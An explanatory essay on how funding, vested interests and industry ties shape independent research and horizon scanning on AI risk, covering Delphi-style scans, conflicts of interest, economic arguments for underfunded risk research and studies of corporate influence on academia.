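# Independent research on AI risk: funding, vested interests and the search for emerging dangers

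## What horizon scanning is and what independence means

Horizon scanning is a structured search for early signs of new risks or opportunities, done to inform decisions before they become urgent. Health agencies, government departments and conservation scientists all use it. They look for weak signs, such as a single early paper on a new technique, an odd disease report, or a trend that only specialists know about. Many of these signs will come to nothing, so scanners sort through a great many to pick out the few that deserve a closer look.

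*Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024) gives an example of how early a scan can identify an issue. The first annual scan of global conservation issues, in 2009, listed microplastic pollution. When researchers surveyed 12 global conservation organisations the next year, 77% had not heard of it.

The search is harder for artificial intelligence (AI) because much of the evidence about the newest systems is held by frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models of their time and profit from the technology under study. Much of the outside funding comes from donors with firm views about which dangers are real. Whether this distorts the search depends on how a scan works and where an interested party could influence it.

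### The steps of a scan

A scan from 2017 shows the procedure at work. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, looked for developments in the redesign of living things that could matter worldwide and that few people outside the field knew about. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge led the work. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.)

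The organisers first have to set the question by deciding how broad a field to cover, how far ahead to look, which part of the world to include, and who will use the answer. The bioengineering team looked up to about 20 years ahead. Scans fail when the question is too vague. In their 2024 survey of methods, Wintle and colleagues describe how the US Forest Service tried a scan on "natural resources and the environment", found the topic far too broad, and narrowed it to forests. A better question, from *Aligning Horizon Scanning Approaches with Differing Needs and Topics* (2026), is how sea level rise will affect chemical emissions from coastal landfill sites.

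The next steps are to assemble a panel and gather candidate issues, most of which come from the panellists. The bioengineering panel had 27 members from universities, industry, security and policy, all from the UK or the US. Each submitted two to five short summaries after consulting colleagues. The summaries had to be similarly detailed, because a broad topic such as "regulation of bioengineering" tends to outscore any specific issue within it but is almost useless to a decision-maker. After the organisers merged duplicates, 70 issues remained. Software can also gather issues by searching news, patents and papers, but a keyword search only works if someone has already thought of the right keyword.

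Each panel member then privately scored every issue from 1 to 1000 for suitability, a blend of plausibility, novelty and likely impact. Because some people mark harshly and others generously, the team converted each mark to a Z score by subtracting that panellist's average mark and dividing by the standard deviation of their marks. A Z score of 1 therefore means a mark one standard deviation above that panellist's average. The team ranked the issues by their average Z scores. Any member could keep an issue that was about to be eliminated, and two issues survived that way. A shortlist of 34 issues went forward.

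Before the discussion, each member researched three or four shortlisted issues, generally ones they had not proposed and did not specialise in. The group met in Cambridge in November 2016, discussed each issue in turn, and scored the list again confidentially. The top 20, after one merger and one swap, became the published list.

Handing the list to people who can act on it is harder than publishing it, particularly when nobody in government asked for the scan. In their survey, Wintle and colleagues also separate two judgements. The panel decides whether an issue is new and plausible, but they would leave the question of which issues matter most, which depends on values, to a later exercise that includes officials. When the handover works, it can change policy. The Australian government relies on an online system in which software gathers reports and registered users filter them. The system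 picked up oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought second-hand equipment from a diseased farm in France. Businesses closed by the disease turned out to be selling their equipment abroad, and Australia changed its policy to decontaminate all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

### The Delphi method

The repeated private scoring comes from the Delphi method, which researchers tested in a series of experiments at RAND, an American research institute. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, describes three features of the method. Participants see each other's opinions without names attached. The exercise runs over several rounds, and between rounds the organisers give participants a summary of the group's views. The group's answer is a statistic, usually some kind of average, rather than wording that everyone can accept.

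The design responds to two problems with open discussion. The person who talks most tends to sway the group, whether or not they know most, and everyone feels some pressure to compromise. Anonymity removes the advantage people get from rank or from talking more than others.

Dalkey also observed that opinions usually converge from round to round. Panellists may agree more because they have heard better reasons, or because they have seen where the middle is and moved towards it, and the scores look the same either way. The conservation and bioengineering scans are "Delphi-style" rather than pure Delphi because the panel meets, which brings back some of the pressures of face-to-face discussion. The second scoring is private to limit those pressures.

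No procedure can make the results of horizon scanning independent of the people who produce them. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) writes that the results of government efforts to gather expert advice on AI depend heavily on who takes part. He adds that these exercises tend to avoid the areas of greatest uncertainty or disagreement, which may most need attention.

The method came to the study of catastrophic risk from conservation. William Sutherland, a Cambridge zoologist, and colleagues adapted Delphi for annual conservation scans, now in their 17th edition. Sutherland also co-wrote the 2017 bioengineering scan, and the Cambridge centre has produced more scans since. A follow-up, *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, widened the panel to 38 people from 13 countries. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) applied Delphi to AI in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial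 Intelligence*, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from an existing catalogue. Under the strict definition in *Trouble on the horizon*, a paper on invasive species, surveys of priority issues are not in themselves horizon scanning, because a scan is supposed to find issues that are not yet on the list.

### Interests, conflicts and bias

A vested interest is a financial, career, political or ideological stake in a particular answer to a question. A conflict of interest is a situation in which a vested interest could sway a professional judgement, whether or not it does.

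The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest* page quotes the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, whose 2009 definition is based on the risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgement. The Institute counted money, professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends as secondary interests. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *conflict of interest* entry also includes ideology.

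Bias occurs when a stake in the outcome distorts someone's judgement. According to The Embassy of Good Science's *Conflict of interest* page, having a conflict does not in itself break any rule of research integrity, but it does make misconduct more likely.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell a conflict of interest from a bias. Morrison, Alix and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators*, drew their 18 experts from universities, research institutes, NGOs, policy organisations and industry. One affiliation listed on the paper is "European Policy and Global Precision Application Leader", and more precise application of pesticides ranked seventh among the final ten issues, mostly as an opportunity. Someone in that role has an interest in how the issue is ranked, but nothing in the paper suggests that this affected the scores. Two people who had not proposed the issue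 also examined it before the panel ranked it again.

Another of the 18 experts withdrew from the author list because of a conflict of interest. According to the paper, the withdrawal had no impact on the study because it came at the end. That is fair, but for the same reason the withdrawal could not have undone any effect of the conflict, since whatever that expert had contributed stayed in.

### Five kinds of independence

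Research is independent when no interested party controls its questions, methods or publication. Independence is a matter of degree, and it helps to divide it into five kinds because a researcher can have plenty of one and none of another.

Money is an obvious threat to independence. A funder can shape a field by choosing what to pay for, even if it never interferes with the findings. In 2014 the US military research agency DARPA put $110 million into synthetic biology, almost 60% of American funding for the field that year. The 2017 bioengineering panel included the growth of defence funding among its 20 issues.

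Career independence depends on what a researcher stands to gain or lose later. Someone on a public grant who hopes to work for an AI company has a stake that no funding statement will show, as does someone whose reputation rests on ten years of warnings about a particular danger.

Access to models and data limits what anyone can find out. Wintle and colleagues note in the 2024 survey that useful material is often missing from the public web because it is commercially, politically or personally sensitive. An outside scholar with no obligations to anyone may still have to guess about a model that only its makers have used.

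Independence also includes the freedom to publish findings promptly. Both companies and public authorities can withhold information. Wintle and colleagues describe how a suspected new virus in oysters might hurt trade, leading authorities to delay disclosing it and lose time in containing it.

Finally, independence depends partly on who chooses the assessors. A company that picks its own testers can choose sympathetic or incurious ones, and then doesn't need to alter their report. Organisers with no stake in the outcome can also influence a panel's findings through their choice of members. The 2017 bioengineering team acknowledged that its list reflected the outlook of researchers in two countries.

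In practice, access and freedom to publish often conflict. Embedded evaluators are outside testers who work inside a company with nearly an employee's access, but they may give up some freedom to publish in return. A tenured professor with a public grant usually has more freedom to publish but less access.

### An invented example: six panellists with one interest

In a hypothetical panel, twenty panellists score one issue from 0 to 100, and the issue needs a group score of at least 60 to stay on the shortlist. If everyone answered honestly, five would give it 56, ten would give it 64 and five would give it 72. The mean would be 64, so the issue would stay.

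Now suppose that six of the twenty share an interest in keeping the issue off the agenda, and each scores it 30 points too low. Together they take 6 × 30 = 180 points off the total. This lowers the mean by 180 ÷ 20 = 9 points, to 55, so the issue drops off the shortlist.

The median, the middle score when all the scores are in order, may move less than the mean. Suppose two of the six come from each group of honest opinion. Their scores fall to 26, 34 and 42, the lowest of all, but the tenth and eleventh scores are still 64, so the median is still 64. Even if the six cut 50 points each, which lowers the mean by 15, the median does not change.

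But this protection depends on honest scores clustering in the middle. If they were spread evenly from 45 to 83, with the six scattered among them, the median could fall from 64 to 56, nearly as far as the mean.

Real scans tend to use more elaborate methods. The bioengineering panel used Z scores, which subtract each member's average mark. This corrects for a member who marks everything 30 points low, but does much less about one who marks down a single issue. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* turned marks into ranks before averaging them. Ranking limits the effect of a single extreme mark, but six people can still all put the same issue last. The rescue step is probably the better safeguard, since it lets one determined member keep an issue on the list until the discussion.

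All of this assumes that the issue is on the list. If the only people who have seen the early signs work for the company concerned, and they have signed confidentiality agreements or simply don't mention what they saw, the panel will have nothing to score, and using a median instead of a mean won't help.

A later check might not reveal the gap either. About a decade after the first conservation scan, researchers reviewed its 15 issues and judged that five had grown in importance, six had developed moderately, three had not emerged and one had made little difference. These figures cover only the issues the panel had named. Wintle and colleagues call for research on the issues that scans missed.

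### Who scans for AI risk, and four views of the problem

Frontier AI companies look for dangerous abilities in their own models. Outside groups also search, with varying degrees of access. They include non-profits such as METR (which tests what AI systems can do on their own), university groups such as the Cambridge centre, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The International AI Safety Report, written by an international panel of experts, gathers the evidence in one place.

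People who study this arrangement disagree about what is wrong with it. Some argue that independent work is scarce because early warning is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, and markets provide too little of such goods. Critics of industry funding argue that company money softens and narrows what the public hears about risk. Others reply that companies, donors and researchers can all gain from exaggerating a danger. And some hold that researchers have to work with the companies, which have the models and data, and can do so safely on the right terms.

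## The case that independent risk research is undersupplied

Two British texts from 2014 make the usual economic argument. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014) is a policy brief by seven researchers, most of them at Oxford, who were worried about synthetic biology, geoengineering, home manufacturing of weapons and AI. Two of the seven, Beckstead and Ord, made the same case to the British government in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014), a chapter in the annual report of its Chief Scientific Adviser. Both texts discuss protection against catastrophe in general, including research, and give four reasons to expect too little of such protection.

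### Four reasons to expect a shortage

Lowering the risk of a global catastrophe is a public good for the whole world. Even a large country would capture only a small part of the value of its own work, so governments are tempted to let one another pay for it. For some dangers, a single country that refuses to cooperate could undo what the others achieve. Research is also a public good, because once someone publishes a warning, every government and company can use it for free.

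The dangers also have no precedent. People usually start paying attention to a risk after it has hurt somebody, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no chance to learn from it. The Future of Humanity Institute researchers add that in an ordinary market, a few speculators who take an odd possibility seriously can move the price even if everyone else ignores it. A global public good has no such price, so the countries that would share the cost have to agree on how big the risk is, which is hard when every estimate is partly guesswork. In a 2012 survey that Beckstead and Ord discuss, the median respondent put an 8% chance on an "extremely bad" outcome from advanced AI, but only 29 of the 100 AI researchers approached replied. Beckstead and Ord also doubt that building AI systems makes anyone an expert on how those systems will affect society.

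Acting on these risks would probably mean regulation, whose costs fall on a few companies and regulators. The benefits are spread thinly over everyone else, and people don't notice the accidents that a safety rule prevents. Companies therefore have a strong reason to lobby and the public has hardly any, which Beckstead and Ord call "a classic recipe for regulatory failure". Their 2014 argument was about regulation, so its link to research is looser, but it can be extended to research because a company that opposes a rule has little reason to pay for a study that would justify it.

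Finally, many of the people who would benefit from this research have not been born yet. They have no vote, and politicians who face an election every few years gain little by protecting them.

Neglect of future generations may matter less than it seems. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more even if future generations don't count. Using Toby Ord's published estimates, they put the chance that AI, an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war kills at least five billion people over the next century at 17% or more. Spread evenly, that is about 1.85% per decade. After they allow for survivors and for people who die of something else first, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. If these estimates are roughly right,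 neglect of future people can't be the main explanation, because today's voters are underprotected too.

### A study that nobody buys

A hypothetical example illustrates the public-good problem. Ten equal actors, such as countries or companies, would each gain 1 from a study that costs 3. None will pay for it alone, since that means spending 3 to get 1. But the ten would gain 10 in total, so without the study they lose a net gain of 7.

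If all ten split the bill, each pays 0.3 and comes out 0.7 ahead. But if one actor stays out and the other nine cover the bill, that actor pays nothing and comes out 1 ahead, and all ten can see this.

The failure isn't inevitable. Four actors could split the cost at 0.75 each, and each would still gain 0.25. If the actors are unequal, one may gain enough to fund the research alone. An actor with a gain of 4 will pay the whole 3 even if the other nine contribute nothing.

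This is a problem for the 2014 argument, because the United States looks rather like that large actor. Shulman and Thornley base their case on the risk to American citizens and still conclude that the American government spends far too little. If they are right, free-riding between countries can't explain the shortfall. Either officials don't believe the risk estimates, or lobbying and short political horizons are mostly to blame.

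Free-riding still reduces how much research gets done. Suppose a follow-up study costs 1 and is worth 2 in total, and the large actor again gets 40% of the benefit. Its share is 0.8, which is less than the cost, so neither it nor anyone else will fund the follow-up, and only the first study gets done.

The example also assumes that whoever pays for the study publishes it. A company that studies its own product can keep the result to itself, in which case the other nine gain nothing. So a market could produce plenty of risk research but very little that anyone outside the companies can use. This makes the argument one about independent research in particular.

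### What the $200 billion estimate rests on

The Future of Humanity Institute researchers also estimate the cost of the danger. World output was then about $70 trillion a year. They assume no growth and a discount rate of 3%, so they count a dollar next year as worth about 3% less than a dollar now. On these assumptions, all future output is worth 70 ÷ 0.03, or about $2,333 trillion, which they give as "exceeds $2,000 trillion". A catastrophe that wiped out one tenth of $2,000 trillion would cost $200 trillion. They put the risk at 10% per century, or 0.1% a year, so the expected cost is 0.1% of $200 trillion, or $200 billion a year.

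The result is proportional to both the risk and the share of value lost, and there is little evidence for either number. The 10% risk comes from a survey of people at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, who presumably did not consider the risks negligible. The one-tenth share is an assumption that the researchers describe as conservative. With a risk of 1% per century, the result falls to $20 billion. The discount rate matters less, with a rate of 5% giving $140 billion. The researchers left out economic growth, people's dislike of large gambles, and the non-monetary value of civilisation, all of which would raise the figure.

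The $200 billion is an expected loss, so it is the most that a risk-neutral world should pay to eliminate the danger completely. No programme can promise that, so a sensible budget would be smaller. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best level of spending on information security is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. It is often far less, because the last bits of risk are the most expensive to remove. Applied to the 2014 figure, their rule would give at most $74 billion a year for every kind of protection against every technology, and research would be only a fraction of that. Nobody knows whether a rule about information security also holds for the collapse of civilisation.

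The missing piece is how much risk each dollar removes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, includes it. In his model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers:

- the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending (he suggests at least 0.01)
- the risk itself (1%)
- the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption (about 180, from the $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a life)

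Multiplying these gives 1.8%. His full model, with more detailed assumptions, gives 15.8% of GDP a year in the baseline case and an average above 8% across many simulations, with no weight on future generations.

Jones acknowledges that the right amount to spend is zero when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. With his other baseline values unchanged, his equation gives zero when the risk is below about 0.24%. The baseline also assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the risk that spending can remove, though nobody has measured such an effect.

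*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) goes even further, finding that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to eliminate the risk from AI, even on risk estimates at the very low end of expert opinion. But it compares a world with risky AI to one in which spending has made AI completely safe, so this estimate, too, is for a level of safety that nobody can provide.

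All of these estimates point towards more spending, since Growiec and Prettner put actual spending on AI safety close to zero percent of GDP, but they are much less useful for deciding how much to spend. If the right amount could be anything from nothing to 15% of GDP, depending on the size of the risk and how well money reduces it, then finding out is very valuable. That is probably the best economic argument for research in particular, and it holds even if most of the estimates are badly wrong.

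### What a researcher gains and loses

Funding alone doesn't ensure that risk research gets done, because researchers still have to choose to do it. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) summarises Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 explanation of why rewarding tasks that an employer can measure draws effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. This can discourage risk research, because disasters that didn't happen are harder to count than papers.

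*The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) reports interviews from a neighbouring field. One interviewee described PhD students who spend months on engineering to get a system into use, with no clear route to a paper, while their peers publish three papers a year. Another had presented fieldwork as an "applications" section to get papers accepted. Someone who spends a year looking for early signs of a danger and finds none is likely to have similar trouble publishing.

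The best direct evidence on AI risk researchers is more mixed. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They asked how much each obstacle had held people back from studies with human participants, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, while effects on publication averaged 1.0 and effects on careers 0.93.

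So career worries look like a minor obstacle, at least for this kind of study. But the survey could only reach people who had entered the field, so it missed anyone whom those worries had kept out. A few interviewees faced severe pressure. One PhD student, whose adviser only wanted better benchmark scores, planned to keep the thesis looking like ordinary AI research while fitting in the work the student thought important. Pay presumably adds to the pressure, since the developer of an advanced model would like to hire the people best able to examine it.

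Stigma was once a larger problem. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, recalls the conversations in 2012 that led to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He remarked to the astronomer Martin Rees that some of the subjects they wanted to study were seen as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project mattered. They hoped Cambridge's name would make the subjects respectable enough for someone to check which risks were real.

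Price calls the underlying problem a reputation trap. Scientists avoid a disreputable subject because working on it would damage their own reputations, and those already working on it can't restore its standing because respected scientists don't listen to them. As a remedy, he proposes that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before it deserves serious investigation.

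Price's main example, cold fusion, supports his argument less than he would like. Cold fusion is the claim that nuclear reactions can release useful energy near room temperature, and Price had bet on two of its promoters. In 2019 three physicists ruled against him, finding that neither promoter had shown evidence that made the effect more likely than not. They were more open to his weaker claim that the subject deserved attention given the stakes. Still, a field that takes every outcast seriously will spend much of its time and funding on ideas that are wrong.

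Researchers can also ignore a risk without any pressure from colleagues. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, describes doing so in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on losing control of advanced AI and understood the argument, but carried on as before, "somehow looking the other way". Accepting the argument would have meant doubting the worth of his own career. He changed his mind only in 2023, after ChatGPT led him to cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years.

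It is hard to know how much of the delay to blame on motive, because Bengio also had a decent reason to be relaxed before 2023. The systems in his laboratory were not very good. His account is more convincing about how uncomfortable the conclusion was than about what he should have concluded in 2019.

Researchers also have a reason to avoid issuing warnings, which a change in academic culture would not easily remove: a warning that prevents a disaster can later look like a false alarm. Suppose researchers issue 100 warnings, each with a 10% chance of being right, and 90 turn out to be false alarms. Governments act in time to prevent five of the ten real disasters. In hindsight, people will see five disasters that were predicted and 95 that never came, and the five most useful warnings will look just like the false alarms. Yet if each disaster costs 50 units and each precaution costs 1, acting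 on all 100 warnings would cost 100 and save 500.

Bengio retells an example from 1939. Enrico Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and felt the conservative thing was to play this down. Leo Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Fermi's kind of caution suits a scientist whose colleagues will judge him on how often he is right.

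### What the two texts asked for

The Future of Humanity Institute researchers wanted governments to fund scientists and engineers to study and report on risks from their own fields. The reports would specify which circumstances lead to a bad outcome and how much the conclusions depend on the assumptions. These specialists know the most about the risks, but they also have a lot to lose by reporting them. A biologist who reports that her field is dangerous may prompt regulation of her own laboratory and her colleagues' work.

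Another of their proposals could help with that: a government contact point where scientists and engineers could report safety concerns anonymously. They compared it to an anti-terrorism hotline, except that it would also cover accidents and side effects, and its staff would know enough to respond quickly. Anonymity protects people from blame for a false alarm, but it also denies them credit for a good warning and makes it harder for officials to ask follow-up questions.

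They also proposed an independent review of unprecedented risks, modelled on the Stern Review, which the British government commissioned to study the economics of climate change. Such a review could give countries a common starting point for arguing about how large a risk is. They further suggested subsidised prediction markets, in which people bet real money on future events. These would supply something like the missing price.

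The least demanding request was that governments include these risks in their horizon scans and risk registers (official lists of the threats a country should prepare for). Beckstead and Ord asked for this too, along with foresight programmes and policy research, but not for the review or the contact point. They argued that governments should look into the long-term danger from AI because experts disagreed about it and nobody could rule it out.

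Both texts were written by people who worked in or alongside the small group of institutes that studied these risks, and who could well have received some of any additional public money for the subject. That is a conflict of interest, though they stated their assumptions openly enough for anyone to redo the calculations.

### Who might pay anyway

One objection is that companies lose from accidents too, so they have their own reasons to study risk. This is a good point about ordinary failures. If a product hurts customers and they can tell, the company bears much of the loss and will want to know about the problem early.

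The objection weakens as the harm grows. Suppose a company worth 100 has a product with a 1% chance of causing 10,000 in damage. The expected harm is 100. But the company can't lose more than its own value, so its expected loss is at most 1, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that to remove the danger. Competition makes this worse. Shulman and Thornley point out that, other things being equal, the developers who most underestimate a danger are the most likely to go ahead. Even if companies judge the risks correctly on average, the least worried one may release its system first.

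Liability law is meant to close the gap by making companies pay for the harm they do. On its own it fails in the same example, because a court can't collect 10,000 from a company worth 100. Compulsory insurance works better because an insurer that had to cover the full 10,000 would charge at least 100, giving both the insurer and the company a reason to pay for research that lowered the premium. The Future of Humanity Institute researchers wanted such insurance for research institutes in potentially dangerous fields.

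Insurance probably works best for harms that would ruin a company but not its insurer. For larger harms, insurers have no past claims to base prices on, a big enough catastrophe would bankrupt them too, and an extinction would leave nobody to make a claim. Liability can also discourage a company from looking for dangers, if courts will treat it more harshly for those it knew about.

Donors are a more serious problem for the argument, because they pay for research that has no commercial return. In the ten-actor example, a donor who cares enough about the result will pay for the study on everyone's behalf. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, for example, funded the Cambridge centre's project on extreme technological risk, as Price describes. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, with $30 million in June 2025, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI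 could make humanity extinct*.

But donors choose which work to fund. LawZero's money goes towards building AI systems that are safe by design rather than searching for unnoticed dangers. One researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed said that the safety groups at a recent conference "have money and presence". Another had a complete proposal for a study, costing about $300,000, that would have used neuroscience methods to examine how people interact with AI. It never went ahead because a major grant fell through.

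## The case that industry money softens and narrows accounts of risk

Companies, like donors, can shape research on risk by choosing what to pay for. They also own the most capable models and the computers that run them, employ many of the researchers, and can often read a paper before anyone else does. Critics argue that these advantages make published accounts of risk milder and narrow the range of risks studied, even if nobody lies.

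Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe industrial selection, in which a company funds scientists whose views already suit it and then doesn't interfere with their work. This can soften a field's account of risk without any breach of scientific rules. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, half tend to find harm in a product and half don't, and each publishes two papers a year. The company gives grants to 20 of those who find no harm, which lets each of them publish four. Without anyone changing their mind, papers that find no harm rise from 100 a year to 140, or 58% of the total.

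### Choice of topic

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared what companies and universities publish. The team gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from six American universities. The team classed 1,178 of them as work on safety or reliability, with help from an OpenAI model.

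The companies' safety papers were mostly about the period before release, when developers test a model and train it to behave as intended. Papers on high-stakes problems in actual use, such as misinformation, persuasion, and errors in medicine or finance, made up only 4% of the companies' generative AI research and only 6% of the universities'.

Strauss and colleagues counted 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers, after splitting the credit for joint papers. Misinformation and spam account for about 0.5% of the company papers and 1.5% of the university ones, while factual errors and faulty code account for 1.6% of the company papers and 0.8% of the university ones. Companies have a commercial reason to study factual errors because customers complain about them, whereas convincing spam mostly hurts people who aren't their customers. The numbers are small (eight company papers on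 misinformation) and come from keyword searches, but this is roughly the pattern to expect if commercial interest guides what companies study.

Money may not be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues also blame researchers' beliefs, because much safety research grew out of worry about existential risk, which draws attention to what a model might do on its own and away from how people use it. A researcher who shares that worry would probably choose the same topics on a public grant.

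The companies do publish research on risk. Safety and reliability work made up 16% of their papers, compared with 12% at the universities. Some of what they publish is damaging, too. In 2025 Anthropic reported that people had used its Claude models to commit recruitment fraud, write malware and run fake social media accounts in political influence campaigns. But Strauss and colleagues found that company disclosures were almost entirely about misuse, and a report about criminals who misuse a product is easier to publish than one about harm from its ordinary, profitable use.

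### Framing of the harm

Most harms have several causes, and a funder can favour research on the causes that are convenient for it. Coca-Cola paid for studies of the link between obesity and lack of exercise. The link is real, but a public that hears a lot about exercise may think less about sugar. Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's team argue that technology companies do something similar when they support research on users' behaviour instead of product design.

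Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, grouped 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature* and other prominent journals into five topics by their shared references, and checked the authors for recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Ties were unusually common in papers about people sharing misinformation and unusually rare in papers about the dynamics of the platforms themselves, which fits the theory that industry money narrows accounts of risk.

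The other three topics, including mental health, had about the average share of industry ties. This fits the argument less well, because harm to teenagers' mental health would be among the most damaging research findings for a social media company. The data also can't show whether company money drew researchers towards misinformation or went to people who already studied it. This may not matter much for the field as a whole, since industrial selection tilts the literature in either case.

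A company can also influence how a harm appears by choosing how strictly to test for it. Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's team compare two pieces of research involving Meta, the owner of Facebook. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to well-being, they accepted a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 10% of the time. Joint studies of the 2020 American election used a stricter rule. One of them estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. Considered alone, a result at least that strong would occur by chance 1.5% of the time. But the researchers had tested many outcomes, which makes a fluke more likely, and correcting for this raised the figure to 7.6%. They therefore reported no significant effect, although 7.6% would have counted as a finding under the rule used for well-being.

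The election studies were right to correct for the number of outcomes they tested, since anyone who tests enough outcomes will find an apparent effect by chance. If there was a fault, it was in applying a looser rule to good news. A reader of either study alone would have had little reason to object.

### Dependence on company models and computing power

Many academics who take no company money still need company products. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) read 100 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on AI that deals with human language. Of these, 87 used a model already trained on a large body of data, and nearly all such models come from companies. Few universities can afford to make their own. Aitken and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model of modest size by 2023 standards costs well over $1.3 million,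 and a finding that industry's share of large AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

Aitken and colleagues then examined the works each paper most depended on, which were its models, datasets and previous best scores. In every category, most works from 2022 had at least one author from a company. An earlier count had put industry's share of all papers in the field that year at 13.3%, so the team concluded that researchers relied on industry at least three times as much as one would expect.

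The factor of three is doubtful because other counts give a much higher baseline. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) found that 36% of papers from 2022, in a somewhat different set of venues, had at least one author employed by any for-profit company. A bare majority is only about 1.4 times that share. Industry work is still used more than its share of papers would predict, but part of the reason may be that it is good and free to use.

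Outside researchers who study AI risk depend on companies and can examine only what a company releases, on the terms it sets. They usually can't inspect the training data or see how the public uses the product. This limits the questions they can ask, even if the company never interferes.

Aitken and colleagues add that reliance on companies doesn't prove capture, in which a body meant to study or check an industry comes to serve that industry's interests. Proving capture would require showing that researchers would have asked different questions, or described their results differently, without the companies. Aitken and colleagues suggest comparing periods or subfields with more and less industry involvement.

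### Hopes of a grant or a job

*Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (Kirkham, 2022) explains how a company can influence academics it has never paid. Public funders often favour proposals that have an industrial partner, so good relations with a company can help academics win public money. Microsoft Research was a partner on grants worth more than £340 million from Britain's engineering research council. Universities count grant income when they assess staff. Doctoral students take internships at the companies, often through their supervisors' contacts, and many go on to work there. Academics and students who may need a company's help with grants, internships or jobs therefore have a reason to soften their criticism of it.

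This is an argument from incentives, and Kirkham has no figures on how many researchers hold back. People who soften a sentence or drop a project for this reason are unlikely to say so, and may not notice they have done it. In Bo and colleagues' survey of safety and ethics researchers, career worries ranked as a minor obstacle, but the question was about studies with human participants, not criticism of possible employers.

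*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) retells a well-documented case from the tobacco industry. Law students at the University of Toronto helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. Imperial Tobacco, which had regularly funded the law faculty's annual conference, then withheld its money. The paper's examples from technology are less clear-cut. A former employee in Google's policy and public relations department described using a professor to influence policy, but Google denies that policy influence drives its work with universities in any way.

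### The comparison with Big Tobacco

The Toronto case is part of Abdalla and Abdalla's longer comparison of technology and tobacco companies. They used histories of the tobacco industry to identify four reasons it funded universities: to look socially responsible, to influence universities' decisions and events, to steer individual scientists' research, and to find sympathetic academics who could be useful in court or before lawmakers. They then looked for the same effects in the conduct of 14 technology companies.

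In 1954, as the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer was reaching the public, tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in over 400 newspapers, promising to put people's health before every other consideration. They also set up a council to fund independent research. By 1986 it had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the science was good, but lawyers usually chose the projects, and they turned down proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous. They favored research on other possible causes of lung disease, such as keeping pet birds. In a 1990 trial over the harm from cigarettes, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported. The industry's motive became public only when lawsuits brought out its internal documents.

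Abdalla and Abdalla searched the published CVs and websites of the 267 research professors in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for money from 14 technology companies. They could establish the funding of 149 professors, of whom 77 (52%) had at some point received a grant or award from one of the companies. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI since 2015, 19 out of 33 (58%) had. Including doctoral funding and past jobs, such as internships, raised the shares to 84% overall and 97% for those who wrote on ethics.

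These counts stop in 2020, so they don't describe current funding, and they were uncertain even then. The funding of 118 of the 267 professors was unknown, so the true share who had taken company money could be anywhere from 29%, if none of those 118 had, to 73%, if all of them had. The 58% for ethics researchers also matches the share among AI researchers in general (48 of 83). Companies seem to have funded AI researchers widely, without singling out those who study AI's harms.

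The broader definition of a tie counts even a past internship. Mohamed Abdalla discloses that he was once an intern at Google, so he has a tie to Big Tech by his own test, yet he compared Google to a tobacco company. A tie shows that someone was exposed to influence, but not how that influence affected them.

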